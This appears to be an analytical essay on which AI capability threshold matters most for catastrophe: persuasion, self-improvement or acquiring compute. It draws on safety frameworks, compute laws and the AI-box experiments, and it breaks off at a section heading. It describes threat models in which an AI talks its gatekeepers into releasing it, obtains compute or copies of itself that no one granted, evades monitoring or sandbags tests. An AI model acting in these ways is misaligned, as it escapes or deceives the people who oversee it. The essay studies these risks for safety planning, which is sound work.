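# Persuasion, self-modification or acquiring compute: which AI capability threshold matters most for catastrophic risk

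## What a capability threshold is and how it is used

A capability threshold is a level of some ability at which an AI developer or a government says that risk changes enough to require action. The action might be tighter security around the model, limits on who can use it, or a decision not to release it. Developers have written thresholds for hacking, helping with biological and chemical weapons, manipulating people, and doing AI research.

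Several writers on AI risk single out one ability as the one that could let an AI system cause a catastrophe. The three main candidates are persuading people, improving itself or its successors, and obtaining computing power that no one granted it. To judge between them, it helps to know what developers test models for and how they respond to worrying results.

### Capability, propensity and affordances

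A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. Affordances are the tools, permissions and resources that people give the model in a particular setting, such as a web browser, a company email account or a budget.

To steal from a small firm unnoticed, a bookkeeper has to know how to disguise a payment (capability), be willing to do it (propensity) and have access to the bank account (affordance). If any of these is missing, the theft doesn't happen. In the same way, a model that could write working malware does no damage if it refuses to write it, or if nothing it writes reaches another computer.

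The bad intention in this comparison can also come from someone else, as when a crooked partner orders the bookkeeper to move the money. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes misuse, where a person directs the model's abilities towards harm, from misalignment, where the model applies them harmfully without anyone wanting it to. Some capabilities also bring access with them. A bookkeeper who talks a colleague into lending a password has used a capability to gain an affordance. Persuasion and acquiring compute (the hardware and running time that AI models need) are both capabilities of this sort, so a developer's limits on a model's affordances may be less effective against a model that has them.

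A capability test is meant to measure the most a model can do, while what Shevlane and colleagues call an alignment evaluation is meant to measure its propensities, or how it behaves when it has the choice. They suggest a cautious rule for combining the two, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. A developer who follows this rule will sometimes put heavy safeguards on a model that would never have caused harm, but does not have to rely on a favourable assessment of the model's character. Testing should also take account of a model's affordances, such as internet access. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, notes that a model with internet access can do more, including more harm, and probably needs stricter testing than the same model without it.

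### How a safety framework works

Many leading developers publish a safety framework, a document in which the company names in advance the capabilities it would find intolerable without safeguards and commits to a response. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, describes the frameworks in roughly this way. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (current version 3.1, April 2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, is a detailed example.

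Google starts with a route to severe harm when it sets a threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. Suppose a small criminal gang plans to use a model to shut down a hospital chain's computers. Google's staff would work out the minimal set of capabilities the model must have for the plan to succeed, leaving out anything the gang could already do itself and anything merely convenient. Google then builds the threshold around that set.

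Google treats a model that reaches none of its capability thresholds as acceptable to release because, in its view, the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. This reasoning is sound only for the routes to harm that Google has identified, since a route nobody foresaw has no threshold. Google says it keeps looking for risk domains to add.

The next step is testing, using "early warning evaluations". Some are automated sets of problems, while others are closer to the real event. The Frontier Model Forum describes simulations in which novices attempt a core sequence of the steps towards a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups gives an estimate of how much the model helps.

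The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. A model's first answer to a plain question is a poor guide to what it could do with better instructions, software tools and a hundred attempts. Google tries to supply such aids, including extra computing time for the model to reason, because the people it worries about would supply them too. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. Google can partly avoid the problem when it assesses a model's ability to do AI research. It does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into that work than it does itself, so it can also look at how much its own research has sped up.

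Testing takes time and models keep improving between tests, so Google sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, which are meant to give warning before a model could reach that level unobserved. Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous level corresponds to a score of 80, scores have been rising by 5 points a month, and the next full assessment is four months away. A model that scores 60 today could reach 80 by then, so the alert threshold must be 60 or lower. If outsiders could raise the model's score by another 10 points with better elicitation, the threshold must be 50 or lower. Faster progress requires a lower alert threshold or more frequent tests, and Google provides for both.

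A new frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of ability, gets the full assessment before its first external release. A later version gets another only if it is meaningfully more capable and the added capability could undermine the case that the earlier version is safe.

When a model triggers an alert, Google's staff and, where needed, outside experts estimate how close it is to the dangerous level and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If they judge the model still far from that level and the risk acceptable, the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has proved easier than the ability it is meant to measure, but it also allows a company to respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it.

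The safeguards come in two families:

- Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against theft and tampering. A thief who has the weights may be able to strip out whatever safety training the developer put in. Google recommends a level of security for each critical level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND.
- Deployment measures govern the model in use. They include training it to refuse, monitoring conversations, verifying users, closing accounts and, for risks that come from the model itself, limiting its affordances.

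When a model reaches a critical level, staff also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A governance body inside Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider what rival models can do, since one more model adds little danger if others with the same ability and weaker safeguards are already public. This reasoning is hard to dispute for any single release, but across a whole industry, each company's release could make the next company's easier to justify.

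Google's company post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026) describes the main addition in version 3.1, which is "tracked" levels in some domains. These levels sit below the critical ones and identify less extreme risks earlier. Google applied the scheme to a recent model in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report has separate sections on elicitation, on testing by outsiders and, for weapons risks, on whether the model noticed the tests or underperformed on purpose.

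The phrase "reached a threshold" often means less than it seems to. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had, but could not rule it out. According to OpenAI, some tests can show that a model is still below a level, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has reached it. The final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence.

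### From "superpowers" to systemic risks

The idea that one ability could be decisive is much older than the frameworks. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every person at all intellectual tasks could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

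In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named six "superpowers", or fields in which a machine might far exceed people: intelligence amplification (self-improvement), strategizing, social manipulation (which includes persuasion), hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom treats computing power as something a machine could gain by using these abilities, either seizing it by hacking or buying it with the proceeds of its work.

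Good and Bostrom reasoned about machines that did not exist, and neither offered a test that a developer could run. Shevlane and colleagues, 21 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, proposed to make such abilities measurable. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation covers a model that breaks out of its environment, earns money, and uses it to obtain cloud computing and run other AI systems.

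So all three candidates were on the list by 2023, along with six others and without any ranking. Shevlane and colleagues expected the most dangerous situations to combine several capabilities, and pointed out that a model can make up for a missing one by relying on its user, hired workers or another AI system. Both observations make it harder to justify naming a single decisive threshold.

They also wanted the tests to begin early. Developers would examine smaller models for warning signs before a big training run, test again at intervals during the run, and delay or pause it if the results were bad enough.

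Company frameworks followed within months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with originally proposing such policies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a similar list of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

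Of the three capabilities, only manipulation has its own category in that scheme. OpenAI, which uses the same four categories, places self-improvement under loss of control, as one way people might lose the ability to direct or shut down a model. It mentions acquiring resources only as an example of what a model at the highest tier of that category could do.

The documents also disagree on how bad an outcome has to be. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The severe harms in OpenAI's framework include single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An ability that falls far short of causing the larger disaster could well be enough to cause the smaller one.

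### Thresholds measured in training compute

Laws often use a different kind of threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models above 10^26, ten times as many. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI.

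Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer can count training operations, or estimate them before training starts, without testing what the model can do. But the count is only an indirect measure of ability, and the level of ability it indicates changes over time. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that definitions based on compute may not last, because more efficient training lets laboratories build sophisticated models with less computation.

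In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. His post is covered in a news report, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributed the result to rapid progress in algorithms. The figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's very strongest models having used more. A threshold of 10^26 may therefore still catch Anthropic's strongest models while missing others that were among the most capable in the world when released.

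*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss as another possible stand-in for capability. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on this loss. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but objected that pretraining loss does not account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by trial and reward.

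Figures that Radar Digital took from the post show the size of that omission. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a much lower score, 137 against 149. The comparisons are rough, since the two companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test set-ups, but the pattern also holds among the three Claude models, which at least share a developer. Anthropic proposes combining tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and measures of how much of the work of building new AI systems is already done by AI. That amounts to a return to capability thresholds, with their difficulties of elicitation and judgement.

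As a candidate for the most important threshold, "acquiring compute" means an AI system's ability to get hardware and running time that no one granted it, for instance by renting servers with money it has earned or by breaking into other people's machines. This ability is separate from all of these counts. The size of a model's training run does not settle whether it has the ability, since a model trained with well under 10^26 operations might have it while a larger one might not.

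## What it would mean for one threshold to matter most

The claim that one capability threshold matters most for catastrophic risk could mean at least four things. It could mean that crossing the threshold is enough to cause a catastrophe, that most routes to catastrophe require crossing it, that it comes first and leads to the other dangerous abilities, or that discovering a model has crossed it changes what people do. Two people who agree on every fact about a model can still name different thresholds if they mean different things by "matters most".

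### Four readings of "matters most"

A threshold is *sufficient* if a model that crosses it could cause a catastrophe without any of the other dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's document on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, used to include a possible example. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the first version set its highest level for persuasion at content that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interest. A model like that could talk people into giving it money, passwords and help, so it might never need to hack anything or improve itself. But it would still need access to people. If its developer kept it on a sealed machine and used it only to sort protein data, it would have no chance to persuade anyone. Anyone who calls an ability sufficient therefore has to specify the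 model's affordances, such as whom it can talk to.

A *bottleneck* is a threshold that most routes to catastrophe pass through, so a model below it would be fairly safe whatever else it could do. However, an ability that is necessary for catastrophe may also be an ordinary one. Nearly every plan in which a language model does great harm requires it to write a clear paragraph, which every current model can do. Removing that ability would remove most of the danger, but it would also make the model useless for most purposes. A less extreme example is what OpenAI calls long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model acting alone would need this ability for most kinds of serious harm and for much of the work customers want done.

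A *gateway* is a threshold that models reach before the other dangerous abilities and that helps to bring those abilities about. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) gives two reasons to watch for automated AI research. The first, which is what makes it a gateway, is that AI systems doing the work of AI researchers could quickly produce models far better at hacking, persuasion and weapons development. The second is that Karnofsky expects the ability to appear before similar skill in other kinds of research, because developers are likely to pursue it and experiments in AI give quick results. That early warning would be useful even if automated AI research did not speed up the other abilities, but restricting AI research would then do little to hold them back. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes using "precursory capabilities" to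 make existing thresholds easier to apply.

A *trigger* is a threshold whose detection would change what people do. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI reportedly paused some of its frontier training (Kanchwala, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*) and introduced new monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the model required stronger safeguards. It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused, because the pause also followed a breach of systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI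 models.

Whether a threshold is a trigger depends on people as well as on the model. Detecting even a very dangerous ability may change nothing if nobody has prepared a response to it, or if everyone already assumes that models have it.

### A worked example

The readings can give different answers even when everyone accepts the same numbers. In this invented example, a new model has a 0.5 chance of being dangerously persuasive, a 0.3 chance of being able to acquire compute and a 0.02 chance of being able to improve itself, all independent of one another. Self-improvement alone has a 0.2 chance of causing a catastrophe. Persuasion and compute acquisition are harmless separately, but together they have a 0.05 chance of causing one.

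The self-improvement route adds 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 to the risk. The chance that the model has both persuasion and compute acquisition is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the joint route adds 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. The total risk is about 0.0115.

| Ability | Chance that the model has it | Risk saved by removing it | Total risk if a test confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.5 | about 0.0075 | about 0.019 |
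| Acquiring compute | 0.3 | about 0.0075 | about 0.029 |
| Self-improvement | 0.02 | about 0.004 | about 0.2 |

Self-improvement is the only one of the three abilities that is sufficient for catastrophe on its own. But a developer who could remove just one ability would reduce risk nearly twice as much by removing persuasion or compute acquisition as by removing self-improvement, because the joint route requires both and accounts for about two thirds of the total risk.

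A developer deciding what to test for might still choose self-improvement. Suppose it will pause development if the risk rises above 0.1. Confirming both persuasion and compute acquisition would raise the risk to only about 0.054, so development would continue, but confirming self-improvement would lead to a pause. A perfect test for self-improvement would come back positive for only one such model in 50, but it is the only test that could change the decision. The example includes no dates, so it cannot show whether any of these abilities is a gateway.

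Nobody knows the real figures this precisely, and small changes in the numbers can reverse the ranking. If the chance of self-improvement were 0.04, removing it would lower the risk by about 0.008, slightly more than removing either of the others. The assumption of independence also matters, because a generally stronger model is likely to be better at all three. If every model that could acquire compute were also persuasive, the chance of having both abilities would be 0.3 instead of 0.15, and the joint route would contribute 0.015.

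### Published criteria for choosing thresholds

In practice, developers mostly decide which abilities deserve a threshold at all, without ranking them. OpenAI gives its closest attention to "tracked categories", which are abilities that create a risk meeting five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
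- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a far higher bar than the one in the framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators.
- Net new: nobody could have produced the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

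In the April 2025 version, the three categories that qualify are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication, in which a model sets up and maintains copies of itself on machines it has obtained, is only a "research category" because OpenAI considers its own account of the threat too immature. The company handles persuasion outside the framework, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

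Self-improvement is the only one of the three candidates that OpenAI tracks, but this does not show that it is the most dangerous. An ability can fail OpenAI's criteria for tracking just because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI also counts harm under replication only if a model causes it without using abilities from the tracked categories. A model that hacked its way onto thousands of servers would presumably count under cybersecurity, which makes acquiring compute look less important than it may be.

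The safeguards also differ. At High, the lower of its two levels, OpenAI requires only security controls for self-improvement. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI treats High self-improvement as a sign that research may be starting to accelerate and as a deadline for preparing for the Critical level, which is close to gateway reasoning. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so both the criteria and the safeguards may change.

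Karnofsky uses the term "tripwire" for a capability that would trigger strong and possibly costly precautions. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Like OpenAI, he requires a plausible threat and very high potential damage. As a guide, he looks for a non-trivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The damage has to remain high after people respond. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because early losses could lead banks to improve their defences before the total grew too large. The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon.

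Karnofsky's other two criteria concern what developers would have to do. The risk should be one that could be hard to reduce, since a danger with a quick, easy remedy needs no elaborate commitment in advance. The tripwire should also be described clearly enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that developers could in principle run. For chemical or biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making one. A model that passed might still be unable to help with a real attack, but developers would have no practical way to test this further. Karnofsky argues that they should then act as if there were a strong possibility that the model could help.

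He proposes six tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- greatly improving such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, measured for example by votes changed per dollar
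- automating or greatly accelerating AI research

Persuasion is on the list partly as a warning sign. A model that achieved far more per dollar than professional campaigners might precede one that could manipulate its developer's staff. Acquiring compute has no tripwire of its own. Karnofsky considers ways models could accumulate resources without people, but the only tripwire he draws from that area is AI research. He omits some capabilities because another seems to be a good proxy or early sign of them, so the lack of a tripwire does not mean he considers a capability harmless.

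Neither list attaches a level of risk to each threshold. A company could therefore set its persuasion threshold at a much more dangerous point than its AI research threshold without realising it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a remedy that other industries already use, the risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds for different dangers can be set in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that the dangers can be compared directly.

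Koessler and colleagues found that when AI companies set capability thresholds, they seemed to look mostly at whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and less at how likely that harm was. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company facing a numerical limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

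The level of acceptable risk can determine which ability matters most. In the worked example, if the limit were 0.01, removing any one of the three abilities would bring the model under it. If the limit were 0.005, removing either persuasion or compute acquisition would be enough, because the risk would fall to 0.004, but removing self-improvement would leave it at 0.0075.

### Smooth progress and sudden danger

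All these criteria depend on having a sensible place to draw a line. A common objection is that AI models improve gradually, so any line is arbitrary and a model just below it is almost as dangerous as one just above.

The best evidence for gradual progress is the pretraining loss discussed earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most advances in AI draw on one underlying skill, predicting text, and measures that skill by perplexity, which is equivalent to the loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of OpenAI's scores. Lower is better, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

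Nothing in the scores marks 0.76 as the point where that would happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a 2021 passage with a similar point about GPT-3, whose new abilities did not show up in a standard perplexity score.

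The main reply to the objection is that a task may become practical only once reliability passes a certain level, even if reliability rises slowly. If a task has 100 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Better software around the model can also produce this jump. At 90% per step, the model would finish about once in 38,000 attempts. If it could notice each failure and retry that step once, it would get each step right 99% of the time and finish 37% of the time.

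This reply is strongest for long chains of work, such as running a research project or setting up copies on new servers. It is much weaker for persuading voters one at a time, where a model that is 10% more persuasive may win about 10% more votes. Any threshold for that kind of persuasion is largely a convention, although it can still be useful, as a speed limit is.

How reliable an attacker or model must be also depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can make 500 independent attempts unnoticed, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that people would shut down after its first failed escape would need to be far more reliable. A threshold based on a single success rate could therefore be too high for one route to harm and too low for another.

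A limit on perplexity would also fail to cover later training, as Kaplan objected. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and a perplexity that was safe one year might be unsafe the next.

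OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman co-wrote, calls for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI now proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal specifies neither the cutoff nor the evidence needed to pass (ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Without a cutoff, a developer cannot use the proposal to tell whether a particular model would have to wait.

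## The argument that persuasion is the decisive threshold

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether honest or dishonest. Some writers argue that a persuasive enough AI system would need no weapons, money or machines of its own, because it could direct the people who have them. This argument is more plausible for some kinds of persuasion than for others.

### Four kinds of persuasion

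Suppose someone uses an AI model to try to get the safety system at a chemical plant switched off. The model could attempt any of four things:

- Writing a convincing message: it drafts a leaflet arguing that the safety system is unnecessary, and readers find it plausible.
- Changing a mind in conversation: it chats with a local resident and answers her doubts as she raises them, until she agrees.
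- Getting a particular person to take a costly or forbidden action: the engineer on duty switches the system off, knowing that this could cost him his job.
- Shifting the views of a whole population: over several years, most of the country comes to see such systems as a waste, and parliament repeals the law that requires them.

Language models have already made the second kind much easier. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan point out in *Can AI persuade us?* that models can now respond in real time and adapt to cues in a conversation, whereas older propaganda was a fixed text.

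Success at one kind of persuasion is weak evidence of success at another. The resident loses nothing by agreeing and may change her mind back within a week, whereas the engineer has to act against his own interests, among colleagues who would object. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) also distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. Professed beliefs are probably easier to change, but changing them matters less.

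### The argument in four steps

The argument combines claims from several writers, most of whom accept only part of it:

1. People control the weapons, money, laws and off switches.
2. A system that can direct enough of those people has the use of all these things, and needs no other power.
3. An AI system could gain this ability before it surpasses people in general.
4. People may not notice that the system is using it, so they may not stop it in time.

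The first two steps of the argument imply that persuasion is enough to cause a catastrophe. The third implies that the danger comes early, and the fourth that there would be no chance to correct the mistake.

Few people would dispute the first step today, but it also limits what a persuasive system could do. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post discussed below, asked what an AI would do with power if it still needed people to run the economy. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up work on robots that could replace people, and then take over. On that account, the persuasion would have to last only until the robots were ready, though that could take years.

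### The AI-box experiments

The best-known attempt to test the second step is a role-playing game from 2002. Some people had argued that a dangerous AI would be harmless on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. Yudkowsky replied that a mind far more intelligent than ours would talk its makers into releasing it. When sceptics said they could not imagine any words persuading them to do that, he offered to play the AI.

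The players talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, promising to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if he failed to get out. Both let him out. He then wrote rules for future games. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count.

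In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Overall, he won three of five games.

Only the players know how Yudkowsky won his AI box games, because the rules forbid them to reveal anything except the outcome. He argued that a sceptic who read the winning argument would say that it would not have worked on them. Secrecy suits his aim of unsettling people who felt certain that they could not lose, but it prevents outsiders from judging why the gatekeepers gave in. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is a later player's account of losing to a housemate. One reader pointed out that an AI player could have bribed the gatekeeper, or that a gatekeeper might have wanted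 to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Publishing the transcripts would also have a drawback, because the losing player said that the conversation would have gone differently without privacy.

The known results probably overstate how often the AI player wins, since gatekeepers who hold out have little reason to write about it. Tuxedage, who has won as the AI, wrote in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that wins for the AI were the exception among many games. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

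If the reports are honest, human opponents persuaded some people who had been sure they would hold out. The games are much weaker evidence of how a real guard would behave. The gatekeepers knew that no dangerous machine would get loose, so they had little to lose by giving in, and both of Yudkowsky's losses came after the stakes had risen. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* noted that a real guard could also sleep on the decision and ask other people. Yudkowsky's rules forbid consulting friends and let the AI player skip any delay. However, a real guard might face a far more capable persuader, and for months instead of hours.

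The gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage later stopped endorsing the decision and compared the experience to going through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. Temporary persuasion may be enough if the resulting action can't be undone. An engineer who regrets switching off a safety system can switch it back on, but someone who releases a dangerous model may have no way to get it back.

### How firmly people resist

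Most attempts to change people's minds achieve little. Barnes notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017, and that the studies of propaganda she looked at mostly found small effects, such as one or two percentage points of the vote. She also argues that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost from being easy to manipulate, so evolution should have left few simple tricks that let a stranger control someone. Another reader of the gatekeeper's account pointed to prison guards, who spend every day with people who would like to leave and very rarely let them out.

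Attention is another limit, since even a brilliant argument cannot persuade someone who never hears it. The experimental study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cautions that existing attitudes and limited attention have long held back lasting change on a large scale. It is not clear that AI removes either obstacle.

Barnes replies that nearly all this evidence comes from brief contact, such as a canvasser's visit or a few minutes of television a week. Friends and partners probably influence people much more, though that is hard to measure. Persuaders have never had enough time to give each person that kind of attention, but AI could provide it cheaply.

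She describes two systems that would do this without having to produce arguments that would impress a stranger. The first is a companion. After some months, about half of its users form an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Whoever controls the companion chooses which opinions it promotes. The second is an assistant that gives reliable answers on everyday matters. About half of its users then come to trust it above their friends on questions they cannot check, and they let it filter their news.

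This is a good reason not to treat small effects from short conversations as an upper limit, but it is not evidence that companionship would produce the obedience the argument depends on. People mostly refuse to commit crimes for their partners, even opinionated ones. The 2026 experiment paired strangers and did not test repeated conversations, which were left for later work.

### Rival persuaders and institutions

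An AI system would rarely be the only source trying to persuade people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, reconstructs the position of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead. If every party, church and company has an equally persuasive model, their efforts to persuade might roughly cancel out.

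Kokotajlo (2020) grants in *Persuasion Tools* that the balance of power between ideologies might not change if they all had equally good tools, but expects access to be unequal because larger movements have more money and data to improve theirs. Rivals may also use the tools on their own members, which could strengthen each group's hold on its followers even if it won no converts. Barnes fears that this would lead to stable authoritarian rule or to isolated groups that cannot cooperate. Either outcome would be grave, though people would still be in charge.

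Institutions are another obstacle, because passing a law or starting a war usually requires many people to agree. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's version of this objection, which is that power resembles an efficient market, and that societies notice strange behaviour and push back, whereas a hacker can take over a computer suddenly. The post counters that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over states by winning followers, and that an AI could support several ambitious people at once and drop the ones who failed. But most people with such ambitions do fail, and those who succeed have generally needed a crisis. The post accepts that luck matters, but argues that an AI could wait for a crisis or help to cause one.

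It also suggests a shorter route, which is to persuade the head of an AI company. Such a person already tends to expect good things from AI, and controls models that write software used almost everywhere. By this route, persuading a few well-placed people might be enough.

Whether persuasion is enough to get a model released depends on how the organisation makes decisions. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of talking any one employee into releasing it. If each of 20 employees could do so alone, the chance that at least one would is about 64%. If three particular people all had to approve, and each decided independently, the chance would be 1 in 8,000. The second figure is too low, because the first person persuaded would start arguing the model's case to the others, who trust them as a colleague. Even so, requiring several approvals is a simple defence, and Yudkowsky's game excluded it. He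 suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but left them for others to try.

### Whether persuasion would come first

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the third step on 25 October 2023, when he predicted that AI would surpass people at persuasion well before it surpassed them in general intelligence. He added that this might lead to "very strange outcomes". He gave no argument for the prediction in his post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces.

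Kokotajlo observed that many persuasion tools already existed in weak form, from news feeds to software that tests which advertisement works best, and could improve a great deal without AI matching people at everything. A model could also learn from millions of conversations with similar people, while earlier propagandists had only slow, noisy feedback. Barnes argued that persuading someone over minutes or hours takes much less planning than tasks like running a company for months. The training data would also be affordable. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of people's time, or 30 million ten-minute chats.

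One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* drew the opposite conclusion from evolution, arguing that machines should overtake us in mathematics long before they do in persuasion, because human minds are highly adapted to persuading other humans and hardly at all to mathematics.

Both sides may be partly right, about different kinds of persuasion. The 2026 experiment supports Altman's prediction for conversations between strangers. But Barnes concedes that what people say straight after a chat poorly predicts what they will believe or do later, and that data on lasting changes in behaviour are harder to collect. Data on people breaking serious rules must be even scarcer. Training on chats that are easy to collect could therefore make a model excellent at winning agreement without making it much better at getting an engineer to switch off a safety system.

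Barnes estimated the chance that each system would be possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 30% to the companion, 30% to the assistant, and 15% to a stronger ability she called highly competent persuasion, though she described these numbers as "very made-up". With that stronger ability, people could talk to the AI for as long as they liked, knowing it might be lying, and about half would still come away trusting it above all other sources for the next few days. If long-range planning arrives first, she thinks the main worry should be power-seeking systems, which could use manipulation as one tool among several.

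### Whether anyone would notice

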